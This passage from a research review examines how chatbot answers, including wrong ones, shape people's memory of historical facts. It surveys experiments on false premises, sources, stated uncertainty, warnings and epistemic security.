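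The researchers deliberately chose events that few people know much about. Karell thinks the experiment would probably have found no effect with well-known events such as the September 11 attacks, because people already have strong opinions about them (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). We can therefore learn little from it about people who already know a subject. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but suggests they could add up if someone often asks chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the researchers measured opinions only once, soon after people read each text.

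### Remembering facts from AI summaries

The same research group found that people remember more facts from AI summaries than from human ones. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a blog post by University of Washington experts or a ChatGPT summary, then answered factual questions. The second appears to be the experiment described above, in which people also answered three multiple-choice questions about each event.

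In both experiments, people who read the AI's default summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than people who read the human-written Wikipedia text, so the average reader of an AI summary did better than about 68% of Wikipedia readers. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also remembered more than Wikipedia readers.

About half of the people in the second experiment saw a label showing whether a human or an AI had written the text. The label did not reliably change how much people remembered from the AI summaries. The AI summaries' advantage over Wikipedia appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy. It was not statistically reliable among the 115 Black participants, possibly because the group was so small.

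The AI summaries had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia texts and scored better on two standard readability formulas. Karell and colleagues suggest that this clarity helped people remember the facts, though they had too few texts to test the idea. The first experiment also gave the AI an advantage. The researchers gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to include the information, whereas the experts wrote their blog post without knowing what the test would cover. The second experiment was fairer because all the texts contained the answers to its questions, but ChatGPT still wrote the questions.

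If clear writing helps people remember true facts, it probably helps them remember false ones too. Neither experiment tested this, because the researchers had made sure the summaries contained the right facts.

### How often models get history wrong

The best models make few mistakes on school-level history. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 97%, while the human average was 44%. The exam papers and official answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

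The remaining mistakes were often about when things happened. When asked which of three documents someone had written first, several models identified the documents but put them in the wrong order. Models also sometimes identified the right people or ideas but placed them in the wrong period. Six of the eight models scored 2 to 11 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history.

The essays are more relevant to fluency. On topics that called for an argument against the statement in the question, GPT-5.4 agreed with the statement in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, and essays that argued the right side averaged 14.69. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the marking scheme rewards fluent writing more than historical thinking. People who judge a chatbot's answer by how well it reads could easily make the same mistake.

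Models do worse on events that governments or political movements have tried to rewrite. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 such events, with a factual account and a distorted account of each. When they asked for information neutrally, 11% to 32% of answers did not match the factual account, depending on the model. In one case they asked for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. A nuclear waste tank had exploded in the Urals, and Soviet officials concealed it. A model instead described a dam bursting on 24 August and killing hundreds of people, and named the river.

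When the researchers explicitly asked for the distorted account, the figures rose to between 81% and 97%. Someone who asks for the official Soviet version may know that it is false, so these are not ordinary error rates. The models were small or medium-sized, such as GPT-4.1 mini. Other AI models judged the answers, and they disagreed considerably. For the most accurate model, their estimates of the share of neutral answers that were not factual ranged from 8% to 18%.

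Specialist questions are harder still. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, had historians write 400 questions about the examinations that selected imperial China's officials for some 1,300 years. They scored each answer against a checklist with an average of 27 items. On questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, the best model scored 28 out of 100 with the standard prompt. A model could get a low score without making any false statements if it left out most of what the historians were looking for. Models were especially poor at handling conflicting records, where a short, confident answer is most likely to mislead.

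Other tests also suggest that accuracy falls as events become more obscure. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examines how older chatbots, including Google's Bard, answered questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. In English, Bard and ChatGPT answered about 70% of general questions about the Holocaust accurately, but chatbots did worse on its lesser-known episodes. Those figures are out of date, but if the pattern still holds, mistakes are most common where readers know least. Readers there have less knowledge for a mistake to displace, but they are also less likely to notice it.

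*HalluScore* (2026) found that most models make things up more on historical questions. Asking a second chatbot may not help, because models often make mistakes on the same questions. The paper reports an overlap of about 70% between the mistakes of two models from the Chinese Qwen family, but below 35% between those of GPT-5 and most other models.

An account with a factual mistake can often make just as much sense as a correct one. In *FactNet* (2026), a test of older models on facts of many kinds, 34% of the wrong answers confused related people or things with similar names. Another 28% had the wrong date, such as the date of someone's death instead of their birth.

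### Errors from stories and films

Psychologists were studying how people pick up false facts from stories long before chatbots existed. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false, and then take a general-knowledge test. People gave more correct answers after reading correct claims and more wrong answers after reading false ones. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened both effects.

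People knew they were using the stories to answer, but reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the story, so most people probably had not believed these errors beforehand. As in Speckmann and Unkelbach's trivia experiments, people mistook something they had just read for something they already knew.

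According to *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), readers rely on stories even when the stories contradict fairly well-known facts, and warning readers about errors did not reduce this reliance. Making the stories easier to read didn't reduce it either, although it left people more attention for spotting mistakes. A chatbot's clear prose may therefore not make its errors easier to catch. But some readers may not have known these facts, so the experiments are better evidence that people learn errors from stories than that those errors replace what people already know.

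History films provide a closer test, because researchers can give people the correct facts during the experiment. In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009), people studied accurate texts about historical topics and watched clips from films on the same topics. Each clip agreed with the text on some points and contradicted it on others. A week later, they took a test on the texts.

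One clip came from *U-571*, in which Americans plan to capture an Enigma machine, Germany's wartime cipher device, from a German submarine. In reality, the British navy captured the Enigma materials needed to break the German naval code. *Historical movies help students learn*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that watching a clip raised correct recall by about 50% when the film and the text agreed. When the two disagreed, people gave the film's version as much as half the time.

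The films therefore helped people remember both true and false information, and a memorable AI summary that contains a mistake might do the same. The participants had read the correct version, but perhaps only once, and the experiment does not show what would happen to facts they had known for years. The sample was also small, with 54 psychology undergraduates according to Education Week (2009).

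Warning people about the particular mistake prevented these errors, and Butler says it removed the effect completely. A general reminder that films can be inaccurate did not prevent them. In later experiments, also titled *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, people tried to spot the inaccuracies themselves but learned just as many errors. Specific warnings are hard to give for AI answers, because someone has to know about the mistake before the reader sees it.

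### What-if questions and false premises

People also ask chatbots about things that never happened, sometimes knowingly. Someone might ask what would have happened if the British navy had never captured any Enigma materials. This is a counterfactual question, and the word "if" makes it clear that the situation is imaginary.

At other times, people ask a false-premise question, which is based on a mistake they have not noticed. For example, someone who has seen *U-571* might ask how American sailors captured the materials that broke the German naval code. A good answer would say that the sailors were British, rather than accept the premise and reason from it as it would for a counterfactual question.

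A question can also be about both history and what might have been. Suppose the same person asks how the war would have gone if the Americans had failed to capture those materials. The chatbot should correct the mistake before it speculates, but it may treat the whole question as hypothetical and never mention who actually captured them.

We can check answers about what happened more fully than answers about what might have happened. Historians can use records to establish who captured the Enigma materials. They can argue about whether the war would have lasted longer without that capture, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Researchers therefore can't measure in the usual way whether someone's confidence in a counterfactual answer matches its accuracy. They can still test whether people remember the real events correctly after reading an AI's answer.

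People often fail to notice a false premise in a question even when they know the facts. In the best-known example, they answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a similar mistake about more recent history. Most people see nothing wrong with a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, though they know he was a jazz musician.

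*Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people who missed the errors in such questions later remembered the facts less well. Participants caught more errors when errors were more common. This could be a problem with a chatbot that is usually right, because its users may get little practice looking for mistakes.

If the chatbot also accepts the premise, its answer can make the error more convincing. In The Laconia Daily Sun, a researcher describes asking ChatGPT about a scene that mentions Hitler in the film *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one vividly. An answer about the American sailors might likewise name their ship and describe how they boarded the submarine. In the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, a police chatbot also added details about a car that never existed, but it had introduced the car itself by asking about it. When the user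 introduces the mistake, the chatbot's answer may look like independent confirmation.

One way a counterfactual answer could leave a false detail behind is by misstating the real events it mentions. To argue that the war would have lasted longer, for example, a chatbot might explain when the British captured the materials and how they used them. A reader who is thinking about the imaginary outcome may not question a wrong date.

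People might also come to remember the imagined outcome as real. Gerlach, Dornblaser and Schacter (2014), in *Adaptive constructive processes and memory accuracy*, had younger and older adults choose and perform various actions, then imagine having chosen differently for some of them. Later, people were more likely to say they had performed an imagined alternative than an action that was new to them. Older adults were especially prone to this mistake.

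This is quite different from asking a chatbot about the Second World War, because the participants imagined the alternatives themselves and the memories were of their own actions. Someone who knows how the war ended is unlikely to forget it after reading about a different ending. The risk is probably greater for small details of unfamiliar events, such as whether a minister resigned before or after a vote, because the reader has little else to check the memory against.

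### Whether models correct false premises

Models often leave false premises uncorrected. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions and requests, some neutral and others that took the claim for granted or demanded an article supporting it. They compared models with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

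With reasoning turned on, models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over all the ways of asking, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11% and made models less likely to give a neutral answer. The tests covered models available in December 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, so today's best models may do better. The claims were not mainly about history.

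The researchers examined 240 answers in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57% of these cases, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. But the researchers found that the final answers of reasoning models generally sounded more confident and persuasive than those of models without reasoning. Many chatbot users read only the final answer, so they may miss the doubts that would have prompted them to check it.

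Training models to look harder for false premises could also make them challenge true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested several methods for catching false premises and found that the methods that caught more usually also rejected more true premises. The researchers traced this mainly to fact-checking, since the models tended to reject anything they could not verify.

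This matters more if false premises are common. Wang and colleagues classified 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13% had a false premise. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be between about 8% and 21%.

In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash used web search to check simple claims about people and things. It rejected 94% of the false claims and accepted 76% of the true ones. Suppose a chatbot with the same accuracy checked one premise in each of 1,000 questions, and 13% of those premises were false. The chatbot would correct about 122 of the 130 false premises, but it would also wrongly challenge about 206 of the 870 true ones, so only 37% of its corrections would be right.

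On questions about cancer, the same model rejected more than 90% of the false premises but accepted at most a third of the true ones. These figures come from checks of isolated claims, and a chatbot may object less often when it is just answering the question. Wang and colleagues found that answering directly, without first searching for false premises, gave the best results overall. But their score treats a needless correction as at least as serious as a missed false premise. Someone asking about a dangerous medical treatment might prefer a few needless corrections to one missed false premise.

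For people who already know something, wrong corrections may do more harm than missed ones. A user who correctly says that the British navy captured the materials could doubt it if the chatbot objects. The experiments on headlines found that a wrong verdict can make people doubt true statements, but people may react differently when a chatbot corrects something they assumed in their own question.

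### An experiment on what-if answers

No published experiment appears to have tested what people believe about real events after an AI answers a counterfactual question. The research on stories, films and imagined actions gives reasons to expect false memories, but an AI's what-if answer differs from all of these. Readers know that part of the answer is imaginary, which may make them more or less careful about the rest.

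To test this, researchers could ask people open questions about a range of historical events two weeks before the main experiment. People would rate their confidence in each answer and could say "I don't know". For each person, the researchers would then choose one fact the person had known with at least 90% confidence and one they had not known. Lucky guesses would be less of a problem with open questions than with a two-option quiz, and the delay would make people less likely to connect the two sessions.

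In the main experiment, the researchers would randomly divide people into five groups. The texts would be about the same length and equally well written.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the event |
| 2 | An accurate AI account of the event |
| 3 | The same account with one false detail |
| 4 | An AI answer to a what-if question, with accurate background |
| 5 | The same answer with the false detail from group 3 |

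Everyone would answer the original questions again a week later, with a payment for each correct answer. Only half would also take a test immediately after reading, because Marsh and colleagues found that the effects of stories after a week were strongest for facts tested in the first session. Testing everyone immediately could therefore make the false detail seem more memorable than it would normally be.

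Comparing groups 4 and 5 would show how much harm a false detail does in a what-if answer. If that harm was greater than the difference between groups 2 and 3, the what-if format would be making people more vulnerable to false details. The researchers could also ask participants whether the imagined outcome had really happened. If people in group 4 said yes more often than people in group 1, they would be mistaking speculation for history, even though every background fact in the answer was right.

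The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that a week later, 5% of people in group 4 and 10% in group 5 got wrong a fact they had known before. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 430 people in each of the two groups. Testing whether the what-if format makes a false detail more harmful would require considerably more people, because that test compares two differences.

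A similar design would work for false-premise questions. People would send the chatbot a prepared question with a true or a false premise, and its answer would either accept the premise or challenge it. Researchers could compare the harm from accepting false premises with the harm from challenging true ones, both for facts people already knew and for facts new to them.

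## Sources, stated doubt and warnings as protection

Feedback on whether answers were correct and payment for right answers made people more careful in some of the experiments above, but people using a chatbot at home usually get neither. Researchers have therefore tested protections that could work in ordinary use, such as links to sources, statements of doubt, web searches and warnings.

Sources, stated doubt and warnings are useful protections only if they make people reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 90 are right. If a warning makes people reject one answer in ten, regardless of whether it is right, they avoid one mistake but lose nine correct answers.

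### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 American adults each answer eight two-option questions with help from "Theta", supposedly a prototype AI system. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of them were wrong. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants were not told during the experiment which answers were right.

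| What came with Theta's answer | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, false explanations strengthened the effect of false verdicts on headlines. Sources on their own helped both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. But even with sources, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and sources helped less when there was also an explanation.

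The last column shows, however, that when Theta was wrong, people who got both an explanation and sources answered correctly about as rarely as people who got only an answer, but were noticeably more confident. Many chatbots that search the web now provide both an explanation and sources.

Few of these people had a correct belief to begin with, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about half do). When Theta gave a bare answer, people accepted it more often if it was wrong, probably because the wrong answers were closer to what they would have guessed. The results are therefore better evidence about how people correct misconceptions than about how they keep correct beliefs.

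Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they had sources but didn't open them, and about 20% if there were no sources.

Assuming everyone would have been right equally often without sources, a little over half of the improvement came from cases in which people opened a source. The rest came from cases in which they didn't, perhaps because seeing the links was enough to make some people think again. However, people who open sources may be more careful anyway, so these comparisons can't show how much opening them helped.

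The sources in this experiment were also unusually good, since all the pages existed, addressed the question and were mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that real chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. Such links could make a wrong answer more convincing to the many people who never open them.

Asking the chatbot itself for more information seems to help less. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions using ChatGPT, then tried them again with follow-up prompts, such as one asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases and went from wrong to right in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

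### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. The one about Brazil put its share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

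Participants were right 30% of the time after a contradictory explanation, 17% after a consistent one and about 27% with no explanation. So the contradictions seem mainly to have cancelled out the explanation's persuasive effect. Most people still accepted an answer that the explanation's own figures disproved.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sources, because the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions. The contradictions also revealed the correct answer, since anyone who divided 213 by 430 could see that the share was about half. None of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so we don't know whether contradictions would make people reject those too. If better models contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, people will have fewer chances to notice the errors.

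### What models know and what people think they know

A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, which researchers can treat as the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this internal confidence with people's confidence in the answers. Each of 301 people judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, estimating how likely each answer was to be right.

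The researchers used two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing. It is not the same as the discernment measured with headlines. Discrimination is the more useful measure here because it stays the same if people simply become less trusting of every answer.

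The table shows averages across the three models.

| Whose confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal confidence | 13 points | 76% |
| People reading the usual explanations | 24 points | 59% |
| People reading wording matched to the model's confidence | 16 points | 68% |

With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models had useful information about which were right. People also overestimated the answers' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this, because the researchers included many on which the models had low confidence. The small GPT-4o got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so someone who expected it to do as well as usual would have seemed overconfident.

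In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People gave higher ratings when the model expressed more confidence and when its explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra text did not help people judge the answers. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% when people saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

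Nobody in the study used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, then estimated the effect of matching by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. They also chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which probably makes matching look slightly better than it is. But the improvement didn't depend entirely on this choice, since for GPT-3.5 discrimination averaged 65% across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 59% for the usual explanations.

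Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge the AI, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, probably because they didn't know enough to improve on the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

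Stated doubt might help people more if they already have a good answer to return to, like the parent with the starfish question. Steyvers and colleagues did not test this directly. They found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging the AI's answers on it. However, people rated their own knowledge, as they did in the headline experiments.

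Developers may be able to make models better at stating their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, even when nobody asks about it, but that their stated confidence does not reflect it. The researchers reduced this mismatch by adjusting the models' internal activity as they answered.

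### Saying "I'm not sure"

An earlier experiment tested the effect of stated doubt, using AI answers from 2023. In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For two of the groups that saw answers, the researchers added doubt to half of them, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but..."). Everyone could search the web.

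| | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 48% |

Both kinds of doubt helped people more when the AI was wrong than they hurt when it was right. This happened even though the researchers had picked the hedged answers at random, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong. The doubt probably helped by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, people were more likely to say they had searched the web after a hedged answer than after an unhedged one.

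Kim, Liao and colleagues conclude that first-person doubt works better than impersonal doubt. People's overall accuracy was 73% with first-person doubt, 68% with impersonal doubt and 64% when the AI never expressed doubt. But for individual answers, impersonal doubt had larger effects, both good and bad. The first-person group's advantage came partly from answers that expressed no doubt, perhaps because people are more careful in general with an AI that sometimes expresses doubt. The separate figures for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so the differences between the two kinds of doubt are uncertain.

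When the AI was wrong, people without it did better than any group that had it. Nearly all the people without the AI searched the web, while those whose AI never expressed doubt rarely did. Much of the harm may therefore have come from people not searching.

### Checking answers on the web

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The chatbot was wrong on half of the questions. People could question it further, click a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

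Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Participants were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference, so people did not seem to notice which answers needed checking.

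Visiting more websites did not predict accuracy either, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. This may be because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages name Asian elephants, which did so in a better-known 2006 study. The chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading answers in the search results, so people who checked could easily find pages that seemed to confirm them.

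Searching probably helps more with facts on which most sources agree, such as whether a starfish has a brain. In the 2024 experiment, people who relied on web searches did fairly well on the medical questions, which also suggests this. But Yazan and colleagues had no group without web access, so they can't show how much a search engine helped. Their participants also knew the extension was recording them, which may have made them check more than usual.

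Yazan and colleagues found that people who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, were more accurate, and they suggest checking with a second AI as an alternative to a web search. But each person was no more accurate on the questions where they had used more AI sources than usual. People who consult several AIs may simply be better at such questions.

Feeling familiar with a topic did not protect people from the chatbot's errors. It was associated with more right answers when the chatbot was right and fewer when it was wrong. However, people rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, which may have made the topic feel familiar.

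About half of the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of accepting its wrong answers were roughly twice those of people who had the neutral version. Warmth raised the odds of accepting right answers by almost as much, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues treat warmth as a particular danger when a chatbot is wrong, but it may simply make people more agreeable.

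### Warnings about bias

A warning is easy to add and doesn't require anyone to know which answers are wrong. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. The 2,582 participants wrote about social issues, some with an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of those who had used the assistant were closer to that side.

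Telling people about the bias, either before or after the writing task, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team because both methods had protected people from misinformation in earlier research.

One possible reason is that the warnings gave people no particular mistake to look for. In the experiments with history films, specific warnings prevented errors but general reminders did not. Another possible reason is that people who had just written an argument thought of it as their own. In the experiment on ideas from a chatbot, people often claimed the ideas as theirs after putting them into their own words.

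These experiments were about opinions, such as what a society should do about a contested issue. A change in such an opinion doesn't count as a loss of knowledge, so we can't tell from the results whether a warning would help someone keep a correct factual belief. Autocomplete also differs from a chatbot's answer because it offers a few words at a time while people are busy with something else.

### What the protections cost

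Whether a protection is worth using depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment with Theta, people made the fewest mistakes on its wrong answers when they got sources without an explanation, but they did better on its right answers when they got both. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right on 900 of 1,000 questions, showing them sources without explanations would lead them to answer about nine more questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but about 59 fewer when it was right. Sources alone would be the better choice only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time.

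People also like explanations. They thought correct answers with sources were much better justified when an explanation was included, so a company that removed explanations might lose users. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest moving the sources above the explanation, which might draw more attention to the sources with little downside.

The same calculation shows why stated doubt has to depend on the model's confidence. In the 2024 experiment, first-person doubt lowered people's accuracy by about 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time added such doubt to all 1,000 answers, people would lose about 27 right answers and gain about 8. First-person doubt would improve overall accuracy only for answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 57%.

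Doubt can also put people off using an AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's willingness to use the system averaged 2.91 when it sometimes expressed doubt in the first person and 3.25 when it never did. Impersonal doubt did not have this effect. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has some reason to make it sound sure, or at least to stop it from saying "I'm not sure".

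Checking sources takes time. People who opened one of Theta's links spent about 2.1 minutes on the question, and those who had links but didn't open them spent 1.1. The extra minute is reasonable for a medical question, but few people would spend it on every chatbot answer.

General suspicion mostly replaces one kind of mistake with another. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was harder for the chatbot were more likely to be right when the chatbot was wrong. Their odds were about two and a half times as high for each additional standard deviation of perceived difficulty. When the chatbot was right, their odds were almost 80% lower. Familiarity with AI terms looked more promising, because people who reported more of it did better when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. But the researchers did not teach anyone these terms,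 so people who knew them may have differed in other ways.

Distrust can also spread from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use the same simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Its accuracy differed between the tasks, but for every 10 percentage points higher that people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. As they saw how well it did, they changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. If warnings work in the same way, a deserved warning about a chatbot's history answers could make people too suspicious of its grammar corrections, and they could be slow to learn that those are good.

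A warning can even help people keep a false belief. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held, and it tried to correct them. Warning people that ChatGPT was politically biased made the corrections less effective, with no reliable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

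## What the findings mean for epistemic security

Most of the experiments so far measured how a wrong AI answer affects one person. Its effect on a society also depends on whether other people notice the mistake and correct it. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a 2020 report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Seger, Avin and colleagues define epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. They wanted to know whether a democracy could still act together in a crisis such as a pandemic.

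Later reports emphasize the supply of information more. Demos, a British think tank, defines epistemic security as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". Tech Policy Press describes it as the protection of information ecosystems, supply chains and infrastructure. Demos also applied the idea to chatbots in *Electoral Hallucinations*, for which its researchers tested ChatGPT, Grok and three other AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election.

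The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sorts similar concerns into three categories. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, these are malicious use, including manipulation; malfunctions, including unreliable answers; and systemic risks, including risks to human autonomy. Using an AI to promote a conspiracy theory would be malicious use, and a chatbot getting a date wrong would be a malfunction.

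### Three kinds of harm

When many people ask the same model, they may pick up the same errors, which can make the group less accurate even if each person becomes more accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each person is right much more often, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. Real people already share news sources and misconceptions, so their majority would be right less than 98% of the time without the chatbot, and copying it might even make the majority more accurate.

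A different harm arises when people still know something but no longer defend it. The parent who drops from 95% to 70% confidence that starfish have no brain may write the right answer on the worksheet, yet say nothing when another parent gets it wrong. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* offers some evidence that AI can lower confidence. Its participants discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried to strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that they could raise it. But these were political opinions, which many people may hold too confidently, and people who become less confident may still speak up.

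People may also come to distrust true information in general. *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) argues that misinformation can mislead people about particular facts and also erode shared standards of truth, leaving people uncertain and distrustful. The paper is mainly about deliberate campaigns, and there is little evidence so far that a chatbot's mistakes have this effect. Wrong verdicts on headlines made people doubt those headlines, but false details about a robbery did not make people less sure of the rest of what they remembered. People who heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory trusted AI slightly more afterwards.

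### Why laboratory rates are not population rates

People followed wrong advice 80% of the time in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but laboratory figures like this one don't show how many users chatbots mislead.

The number of right answers that a population loses is the product of four things:

questions asked × share the AI gets wrong × share of those that people would have got right alone × share of those people who adopt the error.

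Laboratory experiments are best at measuring the last of these. Researchers usually set the second themselves, and they influence the third when they choose the questions. In political science, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. An experiment that shows everyone the message measures only how many people accept it.

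Less is known about how often people ask. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of these users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of adults, but these figures don't show how often they search or what for.

Anthropic found requests for advice on who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). These requests are rare, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations would still receive 10,000 of them.

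### How often chatbots are wrong

The most widely quoted error rates need careful reading. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% in November, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These are not the shares of answers that were wrong. They measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test, which originally had 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models cannot search the web, and their instructions tell them to answer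 only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400, or about 24% of all the questions. With a rate of 4%, it gives 16 wrong answers.

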